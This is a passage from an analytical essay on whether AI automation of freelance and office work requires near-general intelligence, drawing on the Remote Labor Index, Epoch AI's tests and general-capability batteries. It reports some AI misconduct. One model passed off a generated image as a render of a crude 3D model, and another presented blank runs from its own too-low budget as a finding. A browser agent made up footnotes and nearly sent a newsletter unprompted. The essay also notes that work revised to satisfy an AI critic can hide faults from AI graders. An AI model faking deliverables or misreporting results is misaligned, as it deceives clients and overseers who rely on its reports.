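Three people then compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as acceptable as the professional's. The researchers had tried a separate marking scheme for each project, but a deliverable could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

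The human standard for each project is therefore the work of one freelancer, usually an experienced one, and that work passes by definition. A second freelancer who had only the brief and couldn't question the client would surely fail some projects too, so 100% is probably too high a bar for "human level". The index doesn't measure how many projects a second freelancer would fail.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it appears, because almost everything failed in the first round. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The researchers did audit every AI deliverable that had passed. They expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex.

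Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* rates the Remote Labor Index as somewhat more realistic than GDPval and APEX-Agents, because experts devised the tasks for those two. However, the index's researchers keep 230 of the projects secret so that developers can't train on them, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* gives the verdict "Not enough info".

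The index also leaves out projects that need conversation with a client, such as tutoring, and work that needs a team, such as project management, which makes the test easier. Companies tend to outsource work that they can describe in a brief and keep the rest for their own staff, so even a rate of 100% wouldn't show that AI could replace an employee. Back-end programming is left out because it is awkward to grade, but that exclusion doesn't make the test easier, since AI is relatively good at writing code.

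### Six projects in 2025, 99 in 2026

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Manus ranked first of six systems in the first round. Its six successes made up 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value ($1,720 of $143,991), so they were mostly cheaper projects.

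The graders explained in their comments why the rest failed. Across the systems, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted files and 14.8% were inconsistent. Many had more than one fault. One system made a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next.

Some of these faults have little to do with general intelligence, since a simple program can check that a file opens or that a video is long enough. Others are harder to fix. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to AI's inability to check and correct its own work, particularly when checking means looking around a 3D model of a building or playing a game.

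The few successes included making logos, writing reports, coding interactive charts and separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment. A client paid a freelancer to separate the voice, but software built only to separate sounds can do it. So at least some whole paid projects don't need near-general AI, although this one is unusually close to a single task.

The July figure has changed since its first publication. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it as 16.1% on 6 July. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, US export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 had attempted 218 projects, and the rate would have been 14.6% if it had failed the rest. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%. If the new figure covers all 240 projects, Fable 5 passed three of the last 22. In the same round, Claude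 Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The rate more than doubled from one version of Fable to the next.

In just over a year, the odds of success rose about 27-fold, from 6 successes against 234 failures to 99 against 141. In Mertens and colleagues' study of short written answers, the odds of a usable answer rose by only about 43% a year. The comparison is loose, because the index tracks the best system of each round and the setup changed between rounds. Still, AI seems to be catching up very fast on projects it could hardly do in 2025, which favours the timing reading.

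### What changed between rounds

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also improved the setup for July. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' own coding agents, and added a tool for viewing the screen and clicking. Each model had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

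The Center also added a second AI agent as a critic, because the agent doing the work tends to be too optimistic about it. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares everything with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. The Center found that this improved the results.

Mazeika and colleagues had noticed an inability to check work. The critic partly remedies this by changing how the work is organised, without making the model more general. This counts mildly against the necessity reading, because it suggests that some of what looks like a lack of general ability is a lack of procedure. People also benefit from having someone else check their work.

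It is hard to say how much of the rise is due to the setup. In July, Fable 5 had similar tools to GPT-5.5 but three times the budget, and it passed two and a half times as many projects. The Center set the budgets high enough for most projects to finish within them, so the extra money probably explains only part of the gap. For the November results, Anthropic's announcement gives the scores but leaves the methods to a longer document, the model's system card. If Fable 5.1 and 5.2 ran in the same setup, the jump from 17.9% to 41.3% is due to the model.

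A budget of $150 is large compared with a median price of $200. Suppose a client always tries the AI first, spends the full $150, and hires a freelancer if the result is unacceptable. With Fable 5's success rate, a $200 project would then cost $318 on average ($150 plus 84.2% of $200), so hiring the freelancer directly would be cheaper. A $2,000 project would cost $1,834, a small saving that the time spent checking could easily cancel out. With Fable 5.2's success rate and the same budget, the large project would cost about $1,324, but the small one would still cost $267. Actual spending is usually below the limit, so the average costs would be lower than these. Even so, AI may become able to do small projects long before it is economical to use it for them.

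### Why AI graders overrated the work

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI grader that opens both deliverables and judges whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of four earlier models' work, roughly matching the human graders' 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Pass rate, human graders | Pass rate, AI grader |
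|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI grader ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it made the newer ones look two to three times as good as they were. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't rendered from the 3D model. A grader has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to catch the fake. The Center attributes the inflated scores to AI's weakness at operating professional software, which the grader shares with the AI worker it is grading.

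The critic may have made this worse. If a worker revises until an AI critic approves, the faults left in its work will tend to be those that AI critics miss, and an AI grader is likely to miss them too. The older models that the researchers used to set the grader's strictness had mostly not revised their work this way.

So checking a project like the bathroom takes many of the same abilities as doing it. A firm can't leave the checking to software, and developers can't cheaply produce the reliable automatic scores they need to train models by trial and error. A model that could operate design software competently would ease both problems for architects, animators and jewellers. That would fit the timing reading, whereas the necessity reading doesn't predict that a fairly specific improvement would help in this way.

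Text is probably easier for AI to grade. The Center notes that in OpenAI's GDPval, the automated grader agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

### Longer projects weren't harder

The Center for AI Safety found in the July results that AI's success rate stayed flat, or rose slightly, as the professionals' working time increased. METR, by contrast, bases its time horizons on the assumption that AI is less likely to succeed at work that takes people longer.

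The reason seems to be that different kinds of work are hard for AI and for people. A skilled musician can write down a tune fairly quickly, and almost anyone can try out a video game and report what's wrong with it, but the models of July 2026 could do neither. The same models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

Length could still matter within a field despite this finding. Suppose AI passes 60% of short coding projects and 40% of long ones, and 20% of short music projects and 10% of long ones. If 80% of the short projects are music and 80% of the long ones are coding, AI will pass 28% of short projects and 34% of long ones, even though longer projects are harder in both fields. The Center accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI within some fields, such as coding.

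This makes it risky to guess which work is AGI-complete from how much time or skill it takes a person. AI may have every ability needed for a 40-hour project but lack one needed for a 20-minute project. As with the last human task in each job, the timing reading then depends on whether different projects require the same missing ability, such as watching and listening to one's own work.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

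In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI to do three tasks from his workplace. He judged the results by whether he would want to use them. He deliberately chose tasks he expected to be hard for AI, and he spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt.

He first asked Claude Code to rebuild the interactive website for Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than forty adjustable parameters. Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions differed widely from the real model's, and it lacked features such as a way to compare two scenarios.

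Next, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about a survey of forecasters. Ho supplied the data and earlier articles to show the style. The first draft had no graphs, skipped some of the survey's questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims the data didn't support. Ho sent back about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided he would rather start from scratch.

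The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, moved the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website, but he expected AI to take longer to learn to write one. Software has errors that a program can detect, so developers can measure their progress. Good writing is harder to define and pays less.

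By October 2026, Epoch had expanded the experiment. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on Epoch's marking schemes, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. But Epoch would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

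In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, the limit on how much text each model could produce, too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. The analyst would make the same kind of mistake if she read the invoice a clerk had booked twice as a surge in demand.

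In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, with many examples of Epoch's style to work from. It crammed so much information into the chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. An Epoch designer's chart for the same task was clean and simple.

Hong and colleagues found that the models were generally better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. They had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates that step. Fable 5.1 would probably have passed this task, so removing it made the October result look worse for AI. If a test drops each task that AI learns to do, AI can keep failing every remaining task even as it takes over more of the job.

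A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two models that led Epoch's index of general AI capability.

A score of 65% on a marking scheme can be much further from acceptable than it looks, because the work may have to meet every requirement. The chances of meeting each one multiply, as they do over the ten steps of closing a company's books. With 20 independent requirements, a model that met each one 65% of the time would almost never meet them all. At 95% it would meet them all about 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern is similar. The work can improve steadily for a long time while almost none of it is acceptable, and then the share that is acceptable can rise quickly.

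Something like this probably happened on the Remote Labor Index. In October 2025, graders also compared pairs of AI deliverables and chose the one closer to acceptable. Newer models generally won, although all of them failed at least 97% of the projects. Gradual improvement could therefore have produced the sudden rise in 2026, so the rise doesn't mean that AI suddenly acquired general intelligence.

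### Freelance projects and Epoch's work compared

Fable 5.2 matched the professional on 99 of 240 freelance projects, but in the same month it fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own staff. Part of the difference could be chance. If Epoch's 11 tasks were a random sample of its work, it would not be very surprising for a model that could do up to about 24% of that work to fail all of them. The October leaders' rates on freelance projects, 17.9% and 20.8%, are within that range, so their failure at Epoch doesn't show that Epoch's work is harder. Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% is well above the range, so chance is a poor explanation if it failed all 11 tasks.

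A more likely explanation is that an Epoch employee has to know more than the brief contains. A freelancer's client has usually decided what to buy and written it down, and a reasonable client will accept various versions of a logo. Epoch's staff have to judge which experiment is worth running, whether a result makes sense, and what their readers already know. Epoch's standard may also be stricter, since an editor who cares about house style can reject work that most clients would pay for.

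Both tests are evidence against the equivalence reading. Fable 5.2 does only 99 of the 240 projects, and Fable 5.1 makes acceptable basic charts but not acceptable designed graphics.

Epoch's failures are the best support for the necessity reading. A script that counted blank answers could have caught the token-budget error, but a good researcher would notice that 22% blanks looked odd without having a rule for it, along with many other faults that nobody had listed. The cluttered chart is a more ambiguous case. Missing information can't explain the failure, because Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples. A newspaper with thousands of published charts could perhaps train a narrow system to follow its style, but a small organisation has fewer charts and needs a system that can learn a style from a limited set of examples, as a new designer does.

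The Remote Labor Index gives less support to the necessity reading but, like GDPval, can't refute it, because the systems it tests are general-purpose models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. If he is right, the highest rate on the index came from a nearly general system, as a defender of the necessity reading would expect. Mazeika and colleagues make the related argument that an AI that could automate all remote work, without simply having trained on the test, would probably have many general human cognitive skills. That could be true even if a narrow system could do each separate project.

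The index suggests that AI could be able to do a large share of well-briefed projects within two or three years of its first successes. Epoch's results suggest that AI will take longer to do the less well-defined parts of a job. How much longer is uncertain, because acceptance can rise quickly once most requirements are met, as it did on the index. Epoch's staff have already handed over some of their basic charts to AI, so even in one small office, AI is taking over some tasks before others.

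Epoch is also an unusual employer. Its staff study AI for a living, use it more than most people do, and write for readers who know the subject. They also help choose the tasks and set the standard. They don't prepare tax returns, negotiate with suppliers or answer complaints, and AI might do better or worse at any of these. Ho says people in other occupations can't learn much about their own jobs from his results, and he suggests they run the same experiment. An accounting firm could start by having AI do last December's books, as long as it gave the AI only the information its accountant had at the start.

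## How general are the systems that now do this work?

If knowledge work requires near-general ability, the AI systems that do it well should also be good at most other things. The systems that score highest on tests of professional work are general-purpose models, but a company can market a model as general-purpose even if it isn't good at everything. Testing the prediction therefore requires measuring breadth separately from performance on that work.

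### A test battery borrowed from psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI using a score that covers ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. The tasks are adapted from psychologists' tests of people. A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every task, so an ordinary graduate would presumably score less. The battery consists of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model against them, but two graders may disagree.

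| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
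| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Decide which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Pick the higher of two notes | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a picture | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's profile is jagged, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. One of the memory tasks is to format a balance sheet to a standard that somebody discussed earlier in the week. The analyst does much the same when she puts returns on a separate line because the sales director asked for it in March.

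Models can partly make up for the missing memory by rereading long documents or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. In their view, rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

A forum post, *A bad definition of AGI*, objects that the battery's memory tests don't allow external tools, which makes the score of zero unsurprising. It also questions why the battery lets a model reason in writing before answering, since that too uses a strength in one area to cover a weakness in another. The objection is reasonable when applied to work. An employer who gets a correctly formatted balance sheet won't mind that the system looked up the format in its notes. But the employer will mind if the notes run to thousands of pages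 and the system misses the relevant line, a failure that the score of zero gave good reason to expect.

The equal weights are also debatable, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 gets 90% (36 of 40 points) if you count only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but 27% (8 of 30) if you count only the three memory abilities. They warn that a model could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it can't form new memories, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability.

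The project's website lists scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In early 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it work as an agent. He doubted it would reach 100% on every ability, and guessed that even 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

### GPT-5's 57% and its four projects

GPT-5 earned more than half the points on a test of general intelligence, but it automated four of 240 projects (1.7%) in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, which judges AI's work as a freelancer's client would.

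The gap between the two percentages is less surprising because they measure different things. The battery scores each ability separately, whereas a client accepts or rejects a whole project. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning, and many of the freelance projects involve designing something and looking at the result. A model with these scores could easily fail most of the projects despite full marks in mathematics.

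The scores are consistent with two explanations of GPT-5's failure. It may not have been broad enough for the work, as the necessity reading holds, or it may have lacked only one or two skills, such as judging a 3D model by eye, that a developer could add without making the model more general. Its lack of long-term memory probably didn't cause the failure, since each project came with a written brief and all its files.

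It would help to have a battery score for Claude Fable 5.2, which matched the professional on 41.3% of the same projects a year later. If it still scored zero for memory storage, these projects clearly wouldn't need that ability. The view that they need near-general AI would be more plausible if the model's weak scores had all risen together.

### Do all the scores rise together?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers many more models and combines 41 benchmarks into one number. No model has been tested on all 41, so the index relies on overlaps. If one model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the two. A model gets a higher score for doing better on harder benchmarks.

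If the necessity reading is right, models that are more capable overall should also do more whole projects. The index allows a rough check of this. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives the value for GPT-5 at its medium setting. Lee gives the next two values in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Mantell and Stewart report the last.

| Model | Capabilities Index | Automation rate on freelance projects |
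|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The order is the same in both columns, as the necessity reading predicts. But there are only four models, and the later ones had better tools in the freelance test. The index is also an imperfect measure of breadth because it averages scores, so large gains on half the benchmarks can raise it as much as small gains on all of them. And a high score doesn't guarantee acceptable work, since the two models at the top of the index were among those that failed Hong's test of office tasks.

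One number can summarise many tests only because their results tend to agree. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. To measure it, researchers find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between people. With five tests, that sum would account for about a fifth of the differences if the tests were unrelated, and all of the differences if they measured exactly the same thing. In people it typically accounts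 for 40% to 60%.

In language models the share is often higher. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts it at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found about 66% for 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half on a more varied set of tests.

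The share may be falling. In Krakauer's data, it peaked at 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, then dropped to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

### Why the scores might agree

One dominant factor would support the necessity reading if a single underlying ability produced it. A model good enough to write the analyst's report would then also be good at most other office work, because both would depend on the same ability. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" explanation. Under the alternative "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve each one separately because customers want them all.

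AI developers might be making their systems better at many kinds of work by spending money on each kind separately, even if skill at one does not carry over to another. Similarly, a supermarket chain with a large budget may have both better bread and better fruit than a small rival, although being good at baking doesn't improve the fruit.

Pooling models released in different years makes the problem worse. Suppose that average scores in mathematics and in drafting both rise by ten points a year for six years because developers pay to improve each separately. Suppose also that models released in the same year differ from that year's average by about five points, with no correlation between the two skills. Across all six years, the correlation would still be about 0.92. Epoch AI and Krakauer both warn that pooling old and new models inflates the agreement between tests, and Krakauer adds that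 most models learn from overlapping text.

Benchmarks and models influence each other, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out. Researchers write tests with current models in mind, and developers then train models to do well on them.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent explanation after removing the common factor from the scores. In the next pattern, models were good at tasks that require acting on a computer but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't also make its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant. Epoch AI thinks it may be more telling that developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which they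 would hardly need if one ability improved everything.

Newer models differ in similar ways, with the leading ones broadly alike but stronger in some fields than others. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering. Those gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about a year apart.

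Even a perfect common factor would not show how models compare with people, because it only describes how models differ from one another. Models that are better at mathematics could also be better at office work, even if every model were far above people at mathematics and below them at office work. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* encounters this problem in placing people and models on one scale. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

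### Famous theorems and ordinary office work

Mathematics is the clearest case. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any number can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and announced the next day that it was valid.

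On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The same model botched the pilot experiment in Epoch's office tests.

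The equivalence reading fails for mathematical proof. AI helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for 167 years, while leading models were still bad at running small pilot experiments, even though the proof looks much more likely to be AGI-complete work.

The necessity reading is harder to assess because Claude is a general-purpose model, and defenders of the reading have to decide whether such models count as near-general. If these models count, then near-general AI already exists but can't do Epoch's routine work, and knowing that office work requires near-general AI helps very little in forecasting when AI will take over that work. If they don't count, then some of the hardest intellectual work didn't need near-general AI, and defenders need a further argument to show that a sales report does.

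A mathematical problem is fully stated, needs no private knowledge of a company, and has a proof that a machine can check. The sales report has none of these advantages, so it plausibly needs abilities that the theorem didn't, though access to records and a good way to check drafts might supply some of those abilities.

Alpöge guided the search for the proof from a simpler mathematical setting, according to the account summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the code without an explanatory paper. A mathematician's job includes choosing problems, directing the search and helping other people understand the answer, so AI did not do the whole job here.

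Models' weaknesses also change from one version to the next. The Claude models in Epoch's analysis were relatively weak at advanced mathematics, yet a later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A list of what AI can't do now may therefore be a poor guide to what it will remain unable to do.

Mollick found that the remaining gaps in Fable 5.2 had become harder to describe. He gave it a range of jobs to see how general it was. From a single prompt, it turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games. When he asked it to start a business, it considered 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a newsletter for equipment sales reps. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get that plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

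Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game in which the user rang bells. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it didn't catch any of them on its own. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own vague instructions. If the weakness is real, it would affect much the same parts of the analyst's job as the weaknesses seen in Epoch's tests, such as deciding what belongs on page one.

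### Specialised and general-purpose models

General-purpose models now lead on most of the professional tests that get attention. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from 11 fields, even though it did poorly at software engineering. The ranking compares only general-purpose models, so it doesn't show how a system built just for contract law would do.

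In language software, which is a more direct comparison, breadth turned out to help. Specialised programs used to dominate tasks such as translation and sorting documents by topic. According to Epoch AI, models that had only learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text then overtook many of them.

Biologists, by contrast, use general and specialised AI tools side by side. Mantell and Stewart report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. But they use the language models for reviewing literature, writing and coding, so the figures don't show which kind of tool is better at any one task. The Riemann proof also used both kinds, with Claude helping to find the argument and narrow checking programs verifying it.

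None of this shows that only a general model could do the work. Most people now take photographs with a phone because they already carry one with a camera in it, even though photography doesn't require a phone. General-purpose models have a similar advantage, because their developers can spread the cost of training over millions of customers, which the maker of a model just for sales reports couldn't do.

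Price can also favor narrow systems. Kan and colleagues observe that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks, which leaves room for a cheaper system that does one thing well enough. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold already do some skilled tasks well, but nobody has shown that one could do a whole job like the analyst's.

When AI can do her job also depends partly on which of Epoch's two explanations is right. If one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, progress in mathematics and coding should eventually make AI better at her sales report and most other office work at no extra cost. If developers have to pay for each skill separately, it could be a long time before AI can do a task with as small a market as hers.

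## What happened when automation was tried

Engineers have automated some of the tasks that people once thought would need general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and it could only play chess. In 1991 the Jargon File gave vision as an example of an AI-complete problem, but by 2015 narrow systems could name the objects in photographs about as well as a trained person.

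After each success, people tend to decide that the task never needed intelligence. People often quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Sometimes the change of mind is reasonable, because nobody knew how well a chess program could play by searching fast until somebody built one. But if people remove the label "AGI-complete" from every task that a narrow system learns to do, no result can count against the necessity reading. Comparing outcomes with what people predicted is fairer.

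The table splits most kinds of work in two because AI often does one part and not the other.

| Work | What does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Playing chess | Narrow systems |
| Naming objects in photographs | Narrow systems and general-purpose models |
| Translating everyday text | Narrow systems at first, now also general-purpose models |
| Translating text where mistakes are costly | AI drafts, people check |
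| Driving a taxi in parts of some cities | A narrow system, with remote help |
| Driving anywhere in any weather | People |
| Looking for one disease on a scan | Narrow systems, usually with a doctor checking |
| A radiologist's whole job | People |
| Answering routine customer questions | General-purpose models |
| Dealing with unusual complaints | Mostly people |
| Writing code to a clear specification | General-purpose models |
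| Deciding what software to build | Mostly people |

### Translation

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first researchers to work on machine translation, argued that a machine could never translate as well as a professional without human help. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which little John finds his toy box. English readers take "pen" to mean a playpen, since a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A translator into German has to choose between two unrelated words, and grammar doesn't help. Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need a universal encyclopaedia to make such choices, because the facts a sentence might depend on are endless. He thought it was hopeless to try to build one, and recommended that machines produce drafts for people to correct.

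This is an early version of the necessity reading, and it held up for decades. Then in 2016 Google began moving its translation service to neural networks, which learn from many sentences that people have already translated. In Google's own tests on fairly simple sentences, the new system made about 60% fewer errors than the old one. It had no encyclopaedia and could only translate, but it was good enough for a tourist reading a menu or a shopper reading a product review.

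General-purpose language models brought translation closer to what Bar-Hillel had in mind. They are trained on so much text that they learn many facts about the world, including which objects fit inside which. In the field's annual competition in 2024, human judges placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the best systems for nine of the eleven language pairs. Bar-Hillel was wrong to think no machine could have the necessary knowledge, but he may have been right that the best translation depends on it.

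A system can have broad knowledge and still be far from AGI. GPT-4 was one of the strongest translation systems of 2023, but it scored 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of general intelligence. Translation also improved years before AI could do most other office work, which counts against the timing reading for this occupation.

Translators have lost some work, though fewer jobs than one might expect. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes estimated in 2025 that the US would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. Del Rio-Chanona and co-authors estimated in 2025 that after ChatGPT's release, demand for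 freelancers with easily replaced skills, such as writing and translation, was 20% to 50% lower than it would otherwise have been.

Even so, the US government counted roughly 75,000 interpreters and translators in 2024, with median pay of about $59,000, and projected slight growth over the next decade. Those figures combine document translators with hospital and court interpreters, so they could hide a sharp fall among the translators.

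### Driving

Driving isn't knowledge work, but it is the best-documented test of the argument that a job needs general ability because of its rare cases.

The forum post *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* argues that present systems can follow a lane and avoid obstacles, but a car that can go anywhere also has to predict what people will do, including people who mean it harm. Such people might box the car in, throw paint at its cameras, or pose as road workers to steal its cargo. One reply describes a custom in Karachi, where a driver waiting at a red light on an empty road will pull away to avoid being mugged if a motorcycle tries to stop alongside.

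Other replies are more sceptical. One person points out that human drivers don't especially know how to handle a stranger who stands in front of the car just to delay it either. Another says that a car only has to make decisions that people make in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what an AGI could do. Once engineers hear about the custom in Karachi, they can program the car to follow it.

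How much a self-driving car has to understand also depends on its sensors. If it relies on cameras, its software has to identify objects and estimate how far away they are. Lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, can help a car avoid hitting an object that its software doesn't recognise.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a middle position in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019). He wrote that a self-driving car doesn't need human-level general intelligence, but that anything with such intelligence ought to be able to drive, so AGI can't arrive before self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless car project, expected these cars to spread over 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off. His reasoning holds only if AGI has to be able to drive, which definitions that leave out physical work don't require. An AI could in principle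 do every desk job without being able to drive.

Brooks also set three conditions for a real driverless taxi: no safety driver, members of the public who pay and choose where to go, and ordinary streets with ordinary traffic. In 2019 no company had met even the first. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now meets all three inside the areas it serves. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week. Stumpf counts 15 cities, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14.

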